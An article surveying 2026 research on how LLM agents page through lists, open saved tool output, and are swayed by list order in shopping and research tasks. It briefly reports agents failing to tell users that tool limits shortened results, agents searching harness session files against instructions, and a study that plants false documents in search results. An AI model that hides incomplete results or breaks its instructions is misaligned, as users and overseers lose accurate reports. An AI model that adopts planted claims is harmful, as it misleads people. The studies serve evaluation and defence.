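In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models improve their own harnesses. A model examined its failed runs and proposed small changes, and the system kept those that raised the success rate on one set of tasks without lowering it on another. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the changes it kept mainly made the agent retrieve all of an app's data and handle the end of a task correctly. An agent that reads only the first page of a longer list has not retrieved all the data.

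With all the changes applied, GLM-5 completed 85.0% of AppWorld tasks, up from 44.4%. Qwen3.5-35B rose from 22.5% to 52.2%, and MiniMax M2.5 from 48.6% to 58.9%. These totals don't show how much the changes to retrieval contributed. The gains may also be slightly inflated, because results on both sets of tasks were used to choose which changes to keep.

*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) presents another automatic method and includes a prompt it evolved for an agent that manages songs, contacts, messages and other app data. A section on "Pagination and Completeness" instructs the agent not to assume that page 0 is complete and to continue until a page comes back empty or shorter than the limit. If an action applies to "all" items, the agent has to collect every page before it decides what to act on. It may stop early only when the task needs a single item and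 it has conclusively found that item, which is also when the ticket agent could safely stop. Since the method learns from failures, the rule suggests that agents did stop early in tasks of this kind, and that at least some need an explicit instruction not to.

If an agent says it stopped early, the user can ask for the rest. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools called ToolUniverse, found that an agent usually told the user about obvious failures, such as an unavailable service, but often didn't mention that a tool's limit might have shortened the results. This is a qualitative observation, and the audit doesn't include a rate.

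### Search agents with foraging rules

A few researchers have built foraging theory into search agents instead of letting the model decide when to stop. *PatchScout* (West and Dragut, 2026) is the most literal attempt. Its system collects web pages on a theme, such as all US colleges with a support programme for autistic students. A patch is the results of one search and the pages reachable from them through links. One agent writes the queries, a second follows links and a third judges whether each page is relevant.

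At every step the system either stays in the patch or starts a new search. It switches when an estimate of the patch's value falls below a baseline. The estimate can look back, as the share of relevant pages so far,

ρ = relevant pages found in the patch / pages visited in the patch,

or forward, as the average probability that the ten most promising unread links lead to relevant pages. This second estimate is the patch's scent. The baseline is either a fixed number or an average over earlier patches, which may give recent patches more weight. Unlike the average rate in Charnov's rule, it leaves out the cost of a new search, which is small in this setting.

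West and Dragut allowed each version 10,000 page visits and measured what percentage of the institutions on a known list it found. The lists contained 1,928 universities, 500 large companies (for which only pages about jobs counted), 197 law schools and 133 autism programmes.

| System | Universities | Companies | Law schools | Autism programmes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini research agent | 1.8 | 3.0 | 93.4 | 9.8 |
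| Anthropic's Claude research agent | 1.1 | 15.0 | 91.9 | 17.3 |
| New search every 50 pages | 16.1 | 18.4 | 72.6 | 30.8 |
| Switch when past yield is below a fixed number | 14.8 | 23.8 | 85.3 | 39.1 |
| Switch when past yield is below the average | 2.4 | 17.0 | 72.6 | 31.6 |
| Switch when scent is below the average | 20.3 | 20.6 | 79.2 | 33.1 |
| Switch when scent is below the recent average | 15.5 | 24.6 | 86.8 | 35.3 |

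The two commercial research agents had no page limit and stopped when they had written a report, although their prompts were written to encourage long exploration. They did best on law schools, because one official directory lists nearly all of them. PatchScout reached the same directory but treated its roughly 200 links like any others. On the other three topics, the commercial agents found far fewer institutions than the best foraging rule. Part of this gap may reflect what the agents reported rather than what they found, since West and Dragut could count only the sources the agents disclosed.

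No rule was best on every topic. On universities, the rule based on past yield spent 2,457 page visits in a single patch around the University of Chicago's website. It stayed because 2,399 of those pages were relevant, even though the collection needed new universities and the patch contained only 28 web domains, about one for every 88 pages visited. On autism programmes, most patches yielded nothing, which lowered the average so much that even a poor patch no longer fell below it. A fixed number worked better there.

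Foraging rules can also lead an agent to leave a list it could have read further. *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (Huo, Parry and colleagues, 2026) describes every search as a series of choices between judging the next document in an existing list and creating a new list with a new query. Huo, Parry and colleagues compared several strategies on a standard test collection, with a model judging relevance. Reading one list from top to bottom was the least efficient strategy with all four search systems. Writing several queries at the start and returning to whichever list had just produced a relevant document yielded the highest share of relevant documents. A strategy that abandoned each list for good after five irrelevant documents fell in between.

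These results suggest that searching again is better than requesting the next page, but only when a new query can reach documents that the first query ranked low or missed. The ticket agent's tool lists tickets without ranking them, so paging is the only way to reach the remaining 250.

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, used the theory to train a model instead of controlling it from outside. Their system, InForage, learns by reinforcement, which means that it tries many searches and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high reward. The reward is

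R = β^max(0, T−2) × (answer score + α × coverage),

where *T* is the number of steps, coverage is the share of the needed web pages that the model found, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1. The model earns something for finding the right pages even if its answer is wrong, and loses some of the reward for each step after the second. If β were 0.9, for example, a search with six steps would keep 66% of its reward.

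A model with 3 billion parameters trained this way answered an average of 41.0% of questions correctly across eight question sets, compared with 35.6% for the best competing method. Its lead was largest, at 15 points, on a set that Qian and Liu built using the same method as for part of their training data. Removing the penalty for long searches lowered scores on every set except that one, whose questions each require at least four pieces of evidence. The penalty therefore seems to help with simple questions but not with those that need a long search.

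### Does the theory predict what agents do?

So far, foraging theory has been more useful for designing search agents than for predicting their behaviour. PatchScout and InForage search like foragers because their designers built them to, which doesn't show that other agents do the same. Azzopardi and Roegiest credit the theory with explaining how people behave in web browsing, professional search and other settings. They also argue that it fits less well when people have a model produce the information they want instead of moving from source to source. But this argument is about the people using such systems, and an agent with search tools still has to visit the sources.

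The experiment with the two reservations comes closest to a test of the theory, although Zhao and colleagues did not design it as one. Every model faced the same patch and the same cue, and needed one call to open the second record. If the work required and the information gained determined behaviour, the models should have acted alike, but some always opened the record and others rarely did. Changing one model's reasoning effort moved it from nearly never opening the record to nearly always opening it. One could explain this by treating a call as more work for a model at low reasoning effort, but without an independent measure of that work, the theory would be compatible with any result.

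A proper test would give the same agent the 300 tickets sorted by relevance in one version and unsorted in another, and tell it which version it has. The test would also vary how much of a fixed budget each page and each new search uses, and record where the agent stops. The theory predicts that the agent will read further when the list is unsorted and when a new search uses more of the budget. If the agent stops after page one in every version, it is following a fixed habit that happens to suit ranked lists.

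## Saving long output to a file: agents that do not open the report

A harness can save all of a long result to a file, but the agent has to open the file to see it, just as it has to request the next page of a list.

Developers use files mainly to save tokens. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that agents later referred to only 27% of the tokens in their tool outputs, and that they referred to nothing in 36% of the outputs. These figures probably understate what the agents needed, because a result can be useful by ruling something out. An agent that finds the one relevant ticket among 50 never has to mention the other 49. Long prompts are also expensive to process. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) measured three open models and found that each generated token costs 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token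 context window as with a 16,000-token one. In *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), moving outputs of more than 8,000 characters to files roughly doubled how long a typical session could run before the context window overflowed, from 15–20 turns to 30–40.

It is less clear how saving output to a file affects accuracy. As of August 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) found only two practitioners' accounts in favour of the method and no strong studies. Some experiments had shown that files can lower accuracy, but not why. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang and colleagues investigated the reason, using the scientific simulator whose calculations they could rerun exactly.

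### A simulator that writes its result twice

The simulator, PHREEQC, calculates the chemistry of water, such as how acidic it becomes when someone adds an acid. The agent writes an input file that describes the water and the reaction, runs the program and reads the result. Each question gives the water and the reaction, and the agent must choose the value of one quantity from four options. The questions come from *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, an earlier benchmark by Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026). The researchers in the new study ran all 200 questions through the simulator again and kept the 158 for which the printed result matched the official answer and no other option. Without the simulator, no model got more than 46.2% of these right.

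PHREEQC writes its results to a report with many sections. In a reference run of the 200 questions, 163 reports had at most 100,000 characters, and the other 37 had between about 369,000 and 846,800. The agent can also have PHREEQC write selected quantities to a second, much shorter file, which gives the same numbers with more digits.

The researchers varied what the agent received after running a simulation:

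| Version | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Inline | The report itself, with the middle removed if it exceeds 100,000 characters |
| Table of contents | A list of the report's sections and the lines on which they start |
| Keyword search | The report's length, and a tool for searching it |
| Hybrid | The report if it fits within 100,000 characters, otherwise the table of contents |

In every version, the agent could open any file and had 24 steps to reach an answer.

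### Question 121

One question asks for the pH of pure water after the addition of a little sulphuric acid. The options are 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. With the table of contents, GPT-5.1 went through four steps:

1. It wrote an input file, which also told PHREEQC to save the pH in a separate file called `sel.out`.
2. It ran the simulation. The harness returned the names and sizes of the new files, a list of 19 places in the report, and a hint to read specific sections by line number.
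3. It opened `sel.out`, which gave the pH as 2.75065.
4. It answered 2.750.

The right answer is 2.751, which appears on line 120 of the report. The agent never opened the report. It took the number from its own file and cut off the last two digits instead of rounding. In a typical case, the model wrote that 2.75065 "rounds to 2.750". When the harness pasted the report into the prompt, GPT-5.1 answered 2.751.

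The report is only 6,957 bytes and would fit in full under the 12,000-character limit in the ticket example, so its length had little to do with this mistake.

Zhang and colleagues call this behaviour evidence substitution. The agent leaves the tool's main output unopened and answers from an output that it defined itself. The choice is understandable because a tiny file that the agent created to hold the pH has a stronger information scent than a section called "Description of solution".

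### Computed, seen, used

A wrong answer could also come from a badly designed simulation, so the researchers rebuilt every input file the agents had written and ran it again, 11,007 simulator calls in all. They then searched the simulator's output and everything the agent had received. For the 137 questions with numerical answers, this let them ask three things about each run without relying on a human or a model as judge:

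- Did any of the agent's simulations print the right value? Call the share of runs in which this happened *p*.
- If so, did the agent see it, in the report or in a file of its own? Call this share *s*.
- If the agent saw it, did it choose the matching option? Call this share *c*.

Accuracy is then *p* × *s* × *c*, plus the share of runs in which the agent answered correctly without having seen the right value, for instance by picking the nearest option. These are the results in percent for the runs with full logs:

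| Model and version | Report unopened | Computed (*p*) | Seen (*s*) | Used (*c*) | Accuracy, all 158 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, contents | 10.5 | 86.9 | 98.9 | 98.0 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.4, inline | 0 | 73.7 | 96.0 | 99.0 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5.4, contents | 41.8 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 89.0 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.2, inline | 0 | 65.0 | 96.6 | 95.3 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.2, contents | 60.3 | 62.5 | 90.7 | 82.4 | 58.0 |
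| GPT-5.1, inline | 0 | 52.6 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.1, contents | 53.0 | 54.5 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 55.5 |

For GPT-5.2, the product of the three shares falls from 0.60 inline to 0.47 with the table of contents. Almost all of the drop comes from the second and third shares, since the model computed the right value nearly equally often in both versions. One run of the keyword-search version showed a similar drop, so the loss doesn't depend on this particular table of contents.

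On question 121, the agent computed and saw 2.75065, which rounds to the right option, but did not use it. This counts as a reading loss, although the agent would probably have avoided it by opening the report. Other runs are clearly follow-up losses. In 24 cases, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 computed the right value but never saw it, and in 20 of these they had not opened the report. Their own file usually contained a different quantity, such as a logarithm, and they answered from that.

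This changes the explanation in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, which found the same loss in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and attributed it to weak navigation of structured output. The researchers read 30 of the failed runs themselves and found only one in which the agent had gone to the wrong section.

Sonnet also read its own files, in 63% of runs, but it usually opened the report too. It was also much better at rounding than the GPT models. In some runs, the agent saw a number that gives the right option when rounded but a wrong one when the extra digits are dropped. Sonnet chose that wrong option in 1 of 35 such runs, compared with 15 of 31 for GPT-5.4, 26 of 35 for GPT-5.2 and 19 of 27 for GPT-5.1.

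Separate runs are hard to compare because the agent may write a different simulation each time. The researchers therefore stopped GPT-5.2's inline runs on 131 questions right after the first successful simulation, then continued each run both with the report and with the table of contents. After that point, the agent could read files and answer, but not run the simulator again. Over three repeats, it was right 280 times out of 393 with the report and 243 times with the table of contents, a loss of 9.4 percentage points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). On reports short enough to paste in whole, the loss was 10.1 points.

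The replay also removes a possible bias from the main runs, where the inline tool description discouraged further reading while the description for the table of contents told the agent to open files. Both halves of the replay used the same system prompt, and the loss remained.

### Naming the file to trust

Agents might go wrong because they read the wrong file or because they are bad at rounding. Zhang and colleagues tested an instruction for each problem. The first identified the report as the authoritative source and told the agent not to answer from files of its own. The second explained how to round to the precision of the options and did not mention any file.

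| Version | GPT-5.2: unopened | Used | Accuracy | GPT-5.1: unopened | Used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents, no instruction | 57.0 | 83.5 | 63.3 | 48.7 | 89.3 | 53.8 |
| Contents, how to round | 55.1 | 81.5 | 59.5 | 45.9 | 81.8 | 56.6 |
| Contents, which file to trust | 0.0 | 98.8 | 66.8 | 1.6 | 99.2 | 61.7 |
| Hybrid | 5.3 | 94.9 | 67.9 | 1.1 | 98.5 | 61.8 |

(The first row is a new run, made alongside the others for comparison.)

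The rounding rule had no effect. It told the agents not to cut off digits, but they still did so in about seven of ten cases where it mattered. When told to trust the report, the agents opened it almost every time and used the right value in about 99% of the runs in which they saw that value. GPT-5.2 returned to its inline accuracy. GPT-5.1 gained 8 points but stayed about 5 points below its inline score, for reasons unrelated to how it used the values it saw.

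The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the instruction about the report also warned that unrounded values can match a neighbouring option. But the hybrid included no such warning and worked about as well. It is also easier to apply elsewhere, since the developer doesn't have to know which of a tool's outputs is authoritative. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (2026) describes a related design that saves every output to a file and also shows the model short outputs in full. For longer outputs, the model receives the beginning and end, the total size and the file's location.

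### How much depends on the last digit

Outside this test, 2.75065 would usually be a better answer than 2.751. Many of the wrong options differ from the right one only in the last digit, so an otherwise harmless slip in copying counts as an error. When Zhang and colleagues counted every truncated answer as correct, GPT-5.2's loss in the logged runs shrank from 8.4 points to 2.8, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.1's loss shrank only from 10.8 to 8.5. About two thirds of GPT-5.2's measured loss therefore comes from how the questions were built, and that part would hardly matter in an application that accepts small errors.

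GPT-5.4 still left the report unopened on 97 of 145 questions when it had no answer options and had to supply the number itself. Each time, it read a file of its own. It answered 57% of those questions correctly, compared with 65% of the questions where it opened the report. The two groups contain different questions, and the researchers had no inline run for comparison, so these results don't show how much skipping the report affects accuracy.

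A file that the agent creates itself can also mislead it in ways unrelated to digits. In one run, an agent asked which mineral had dissolved the most saw 23.333 moles of talc at the end and answered talc, mistaking the final amount for the amount that had reacted. When the same simulation's output was inline, the agent saw the report's column of changes. The ticket agent could make a similar mistake if it saved only subject lines to a file and answered from them, since the missing notes are in the message. How often agents do this with tools other than PHREEQC is unknown.

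### Models that lost nothing, and what the files saved

Three of the five models in the main comparison had no detectable net loss. With all runs combined, the table of contents changed accuracy by −0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, −0.5 for Sonnet and +0.2 for GPT-5.4, compared with −7.9 for GPT-5.2 and −11.3 for GPT-5.1. (After a correction for testing five models, only the last of these is statistically significant, so the replay is the better evidence for GPT-5.2.)

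GPT-5.4's average accuracy was about the same with the table of contents as with the inline version, even though it skipped the report in two fifths of runs and lost about ten points by not seeing or not using values it had computed. In the logged runs, it offset part of that loss by computing the right value more often with the table of contents. When told to trust the report, it scored 81.6%, about 8 points above both averages. A developer who looked only at final accuracy would have concluded that the files did no harm and missed that gain.

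A sixth model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a different problem. Its score fell from 50.0% inline to 27.8% with the table of contents, mostly because it ran out of steps. It opened files a median of eight times per question instead of twice, and used up its 24 steps without answering on 80 questions, compared with 33 inline. When it answered, it was right more than 90% of the time in both versions.

The token savings were small for the models that lost accuracy. GPT-5.2 used 61,800 input tokens per question with the table of contents, 6% fewer than the 65,700 it used with inline results, and GPT-5.1 used 13% fewer. They took more steps with the table of contents (about nine instead of seven), and resending the conversation at each step probably offset much of the saving from shorter results. GPT-5.2 used even fewer tokens with the hybrid, at 59,700.

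The table of contents helped the Claude models much more. On the 163 questions with shorter reports, *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* found that it reduced Sonnet's input by 55% and Opus's by about 46%, with slightly higher accuracy. On 45 questions with long reports, it reduced their input by 65% and 56%, but Sonnet got two fewer questions right and Opus one fewer. Pasting in more of a long report was not a good alternative, since raising the inline limit from 100,000 to 500,000 characters made all three GPT models use about two to three times as many tokens without consistently improving accuracy. Two of them got two fewer questions right out of 37, and the third got three more.

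Saving long output to a file therefore works well for a model that reliably opens the report. It worked poorly for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 unless the harness also identified the report as the source to trust. None of the newest models were tested, and the GPT models ran without a reasoning-effort setting. More reasoning made one model far more likely to open a second record in the test with two flight reservations, so current agents may skip the report less often.

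### Other comparisons of files and inline results

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses in accuracy. Agents answered 116 questions about long chat histories, which they could search either by keyword or by similarity of meaning. The harness either pasted the search results into the prompt or wrote them to a file. With keyword search, writing the results to a file lowered accuracy in nine of ten combinations of model and harness and left it unchanged in the tenth. The average fell from 83.8% to 72.5%. GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI fell the most, from 93.1% to 55.2%. With similarity search, accuracy rose in five combinations and fell in five, and the average hardly changed.

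Sen and colleagues suggest that some agents fail to complete the extra steps of finding, opening and using the file, but they did not check this in the logs. Their individual scores also seem unstable. Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code scored 55.2% with inline keyword results in the first experiment, but 81.9% in a second experiment under what appears to be the same condition. That gap is larger than the 18 points the same combination lost when its results went to a file. The direction of the keyword result is fairly convincing because it recurs across so many combinations, but these scores are too unstable to establish the size of any one loss.

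*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (McMillan, 2026) found that the effect of using files depended on the model. Agents had to write database queries, with the description of the database either in the prompt or in files they could search. Using files raised accuracy by an average of 2.7 points for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but lowered it by an average of 7.7 points for five open models. Most of that drop came from Qwen3-32B, which lost 21.9 points, and Llama 4 Maverick, which lost 13.9. Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Scout were unaffected. The description was only about 6,000 tokens long, so there was little to gain from keeping it out of the prompt.

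Agents also seldom retrieve old results that a harness has removed from the prompt partway through a task. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting old tool results with storing them and giving the agent a tool to recall them. Across four models, two benchmarks and several context limits, the agents never used the recall tool in 36 of 64 settings, and storing the results did not improve accuracy. This is less worrying than an unopened report, because the agent had already read each result once and a coding agent can usually open the source file or run the test again.

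In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), coding agents did not consult a memory store once in 114 turns, even though the researchers had filled it with relevant knowledge. But when an agent needed facts that repeated summaries had removed from the conversation, it found them by searching the harness's own session files, against its instructions.

Files have a clearer advantage when the material is too large to paste in. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, have agents organise very long texts in a file system and work through them with ordinary programming tools. An index can help a lot at this scale. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?*, gave agents books as files, with or without an index describing each chapter. For a single book, the index made no difference to GPT-5.4-mini in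 Codex, which searched the raw text for names from the question and read the passages around them. With twenty books, the index raised its score on open questions in English from 0.26 to 0.46. A second level of index never helped on a single book and sometimes made results much worse.

The newest study, by Belcak and colleagues, provides the most favourable evidence for short prompts. They tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on long tasks and long inputs, using a harness that frequently compacted the context, and found little or no loss of accuracy. Like most comparisons of this kind, their benchmarks mostly score the final result, so a habit like GPT-5.4's could occur in such runs without affecting the score.

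## Order in ranked lists: what shopping and research agents choose and cite

Ranking the right file higher made no measurable difference when coding agents had to name the one file that needed changing. But a shopping agent may have to choose among several suitable products, so the order of the list could decide which one it picks. Research agents face a similar choice when several pages support the same sentence and they cite only some of them. Order can then change which seller gets the money, which publisher gets the credit and sometimes how good the result is for the user, even if the agent has read every entry correctly.

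### Eight products on a page

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES, which shows eight products in two rows of four. The agent receives a screenshot and has to buy one product for a customer with no particular requirements. For each of eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page with the products in random order. They also randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels such as "Sponsored". The random order let them separate the effect of a product's position from that of its quality, which is hard to do in a real shop because popular products tend to rank higher.

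To estimate the effect of position, the researchers fitted a conditional logit model. It gives each product *j* a score *Uⱼ*, which is the sum of contributions from its price, rating, labels and position, among other things. The probability that the agent chooses the product is

P(*j*) = exp(*Uⱼ*) / Σ exp(*Uₖ*),

where the sum runs over all eight products. If the products are identical, only the position terms matter. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row adds 1.224 to the score and the second column adds 0.557, so a product in that cell has a weight of exp(1.781), or about 5.9. The bottom right corner has a weight of 1, and all eight weights add up to 22.0. The two cells would therefore receive 27% and 4.5% of the sales. The same calculation for every cell gives these percentages:

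| Model and row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, top | 11.5 | 27.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bottom | 3.4 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1, top | 37.4 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1, bottom | 13.2 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, top | 13.1 | 8.1 | 20.1 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bottom | 9.3 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 12.1 |

Without position bias, each cell would be chosen 12.5% of the time. All three models favour the top row, but the best position within it varies by model. The top left corner, where a shop would normally put its first result, is by far the best cell for GPT-4.1 but below average for Claude Sonnet 4.

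The agents also showed position bias when they received the products as a ranked JSON list instead of a screenshot, so the bias doesn't come only from how the models process images. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first entry in the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference for Claude and GPT-4.1, and reduced Gemini's preference for the top row by only about a third. Replacing a model can change the bias more than telling it to ignore position. The preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly favoured the bottom row, and the version that replaced it clearly favoured the top.

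### Two products in both orders

*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured how strongly sales copy influences shopping agents. The agents saw two matched products, such as two pairs of headphones, and recommended one. The researchers added a sentence like "Recommended by audio experts" to one description, then raised that product's price in steps until the agent chose it only half the time. They used the price premium at that point to measure the sentence's influence.

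A preference for the first product would distort this measurement, so they used counterbalancing, which means showing every pair in both orders equally often. Suppose three agents each choose between products A and B 200 times, 100 times in each order:

| Agent | Chose A when A came first | Chose A when B came first | A's overall share | First product's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, but also the first place | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60% | 70% |
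| Always takes the first product | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% | 100% |
| Chooses at random | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 50% |

A tester who showed the first agent only one order would conclude either that it prefers A by 80 to 20 or that it prefers B by 60 to 40. A's average share over both orders, 60%, is a fairer comparison of the products. But the average doesn't show how much the order affects the choice. The second and third agents both choose A 50% of the time, although one follows the order completely and the other ignores it. A tester therefore also has to report how often the agent chooses whichever product is listed first.

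Counterbalancing corrects a study's measurements for order effects, but a real customer's agent sees the products in only one order, which can still affect what it buys. To check for this, an agent could make the choice twice before buying, with the order reversed the second time. The first agent in the table would contradict itself 56% of the time, and in those cases it could look more closely or ask the customer.

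In the audit by Buecheler and colleagues, GPT-4o chose the first product in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. Most of those trials gave the model some other reason to choose, such as a price difference of up to 26% or an added sentence with a strong sales claim, so this figure understates the effect of position alone. When the added sentence had little influence, the share rose to about 65%. When the two products were identical and cost the same, all seven models in the main comparison, including GPT-4o, chose the first one almost every time.

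In the better models, a small price difference overcame this preference. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, the first product lost its advantage when it cost about 1% more. The figure was 2% for Claude Haiku and 3% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-4o mini, the advantage lasted up to a 14% premium. Two weak models, Amazon's Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, still favoured the first product when it cost 80% more.

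Allouah and colleagues' estimates from ACES are much larger. They estimate that a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could raise its price by 113% with Claude Sonnet 4, and by 91% with GPT-4.1, without losing sales. Both results can be right, because the price increase that offsets a better position depends on how strongly price affects the agent's choice. The products in the audit's position test differed only in price, so even a small gap decided the choice. The ACES products also differed in brand, rating and number of reviews, so price had less influence. Within the audit, too, GPT-4o reacted only about a quarter as strongly to each extra percentage point of price when one product came with a claim of 10,000 buyers. An estimate such as "the first place is worth 1% of the price" therefore applies only to the kind of list on which it was measured.

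### First in the list and first to reply

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market where an agent may choose before all the offers have arrived, unlike a shop that lists them all on one page. An assistant agent shops for each customer, and a second agent represents each business. The assistant searches for restaurants or contractors, messages some of them, receives offers and pays for one. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, tested whether assistants favor the business listed first in the search results and, separately, the one whose offer arrives first.

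Position in the search results had little effect on which business the stronger models chose. When shown three identical businesses in varying order, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B chose the third position in 57.1% of restaurant searches and 66.7% of contractor searches, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

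The order in which offers arrived had a much larger effect than list order. Every model preferred the first offer, which won between 60% and 100% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time under some conditions. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference when hiring contractors, choosing the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Bansal and colleagues describe the first offer's advantage as 10- to 30-fold, but in this case it was only 4.5-fold. Percentages like 13.3 and 57.1 are consistent with small samples (2 of 15 and 4 of 7, for example), so the lack of a list-order effect in the stronger models may be less certain than it looks, though the arrival effect is too large for this to matter much.

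An agent that pays as soon as it has an acceptable offer decides before the other offers are in its prompt, so the effect of arrival order isn't strictly position bias. Because the agent could have waited for those offers, this resembles missing results by never requesting page two.

If all the offers are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the agent takes the first one. In a more realistic test, Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from 3 to 100 and measured customer welfare, the value of the orders that met every requirement minus the prices paid. Welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Even with more results, most models contacted only a few businesses. The researchers suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may then arrive first and be accepted.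 They did not test this, for instance by holding back all offers until the last one arrived.

### Which sources a research agent cites

Research agents cite pages near the top of their search results far more often than pages lower down. In *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026), an agent running GPT-5.4 answered 129 everyday questions using a search engine that returned five pages per search. The agent cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at rank one and 42.8% of those that first appeared at rank five. But search engines put the most relevant pages first, so the agent would probably cite those pages more often in any order.

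To isolate the effect of order, Selvam and Ghosh selected 113 pairs of pages, with each pair coming from the same search and supporting the same fact. They swapped the positions of the two pages, left the rest of the recorded conversation unchanged and had the model write the final answer again. In one pair, both pages came from the US customs service and covered faster ways through passport control. The page on the Global Entry programme received no citations in fifth place and one in first place. The other page received between five and seven citations in either position.

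Placing a page above its rival made the answer 7.9 percentage points more likely to cite it on average (95% interval 1.1 to 14.9). This was one of 16 secondary tests, and the result was not significant after correction for multiple testing. An exploratory breakdown suggested that only the top position matters. The effect was +16.0 points in the 50 pairs where the higher position was first, and −4.4, +6.0 and 0.0 points where it was second, third and fourth, respectively. But when the researchers repeated the swap with 56 new pairs, the average effect was 0.0 points (interval −5.4 to +5.4).

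The new test doesn't measure first place separately, so it can't rule out a small advantage there, but it makes a 16-point advantage unlikely. If as many of the new pairs involved first place as of the old ones, an advantage that large would have produced an average of about 7 points, which is outside the interval. Nine of the new pairs swapped first and fifth place, and these showed no effect either. The new test used the pages' original text, while the first used rewritten versions.

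Even when the model answered an identical prompt again, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a page changed. The evidence that formatting affects citations is stronger than the evidence that order does. Pages rewritten with headings and lists received half a citation more per answer than the same pages rewritten as plain prose.

### Which sources it believes

A citation may be only a matter of credit. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested whether order affects an agent's conclusions. For each of 100 research tasks, they generated documents that support a false conclusion and inserted up to three of them into a list of search results. They used two open research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with three models each. These are the average percentages of final reports that adopted the false conclusion:

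| Place of the misleading documents in the results | Reports that adopted the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Front | 66.2 |
| Spread out, wherever their relevance put them | 65.5 |
| Back | 64.5 |

Results for each combination of system and model varied by at most 6 points across the three placements. Without the planted documents, no report reached the false conclusion.

Timing mattered much more than rank. Documents that arrived with the first search misled the agent in 40.5% of reports, and those that could appear in any later search did so in 44.2%. When the researchers added them to the end of the last results before the agent wrote its report, the share rose to 85.5%, the largest effect of all, even though the documents were at the bottom of their list. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later searches give an agent the chance to find evidence against an early document.

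This result and the marketplace result both seem to depend on what the agent does after it receives an item, although they appear to conflict, since in the marketplace the first offer won and the last hardly ever did. A shopping agent that pays immediately never sees a better offer, and a research agent that starts writing immediately likewise misses the evidence that would have corrected it.

### When does order decide?

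In these findings, one model always takes the first product, while rank made almost no difference for some research agents. A plausible explanation is that order matters more when the options are nearly equal than when one item clearly fits the request.

In the logit model, a better position multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by a fixed factor. For Claude Sonnet 4, a move to the top row multiplies them by exp(1.224), or 3.4. That would raise a 50% chance of being chosen to 77%, but a 99% chance to only 99.7%. The smaller gain at 99% is built into the formula, so it isn't evidence that agents behave this way.

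The audit is the best evidence for the explanation, because models that always took the first of two identical products mostly took the cheaper one once the prices differed by a few percent. ACES also supports it, since the newest models almost always found the only one of eight products that fitted the customer's budget or had the requested colour or brand, although its position was random. When one product differed only in having a rating 0.1 points higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it in 28.7% of trials and GPT-4.1 in about 15%.

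The explanation also fits the misleading documents. One task was to work out how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is unknown. The planted document described an invented feature of a real program that supposedly solves exactly this problem. An accurate source couldn't contain such a precise answer, so the false document stood out wherever it was in the list.

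Two results do not fit the expectation that order matters when options are equivalent. The pages in each CITECHOICE pair supported the same fact, yet the average effect of order in the new pairs was zero. One reason may be that the agent didn't have to choose, since its answers typically contained 29 citations to six different pages, which left room for both. In the marketplace, only one of the three identical businesses could make the sale, but the stronger models still showed no preference for a place in the list, perhaps because the speed of the replies had already decided the choice.

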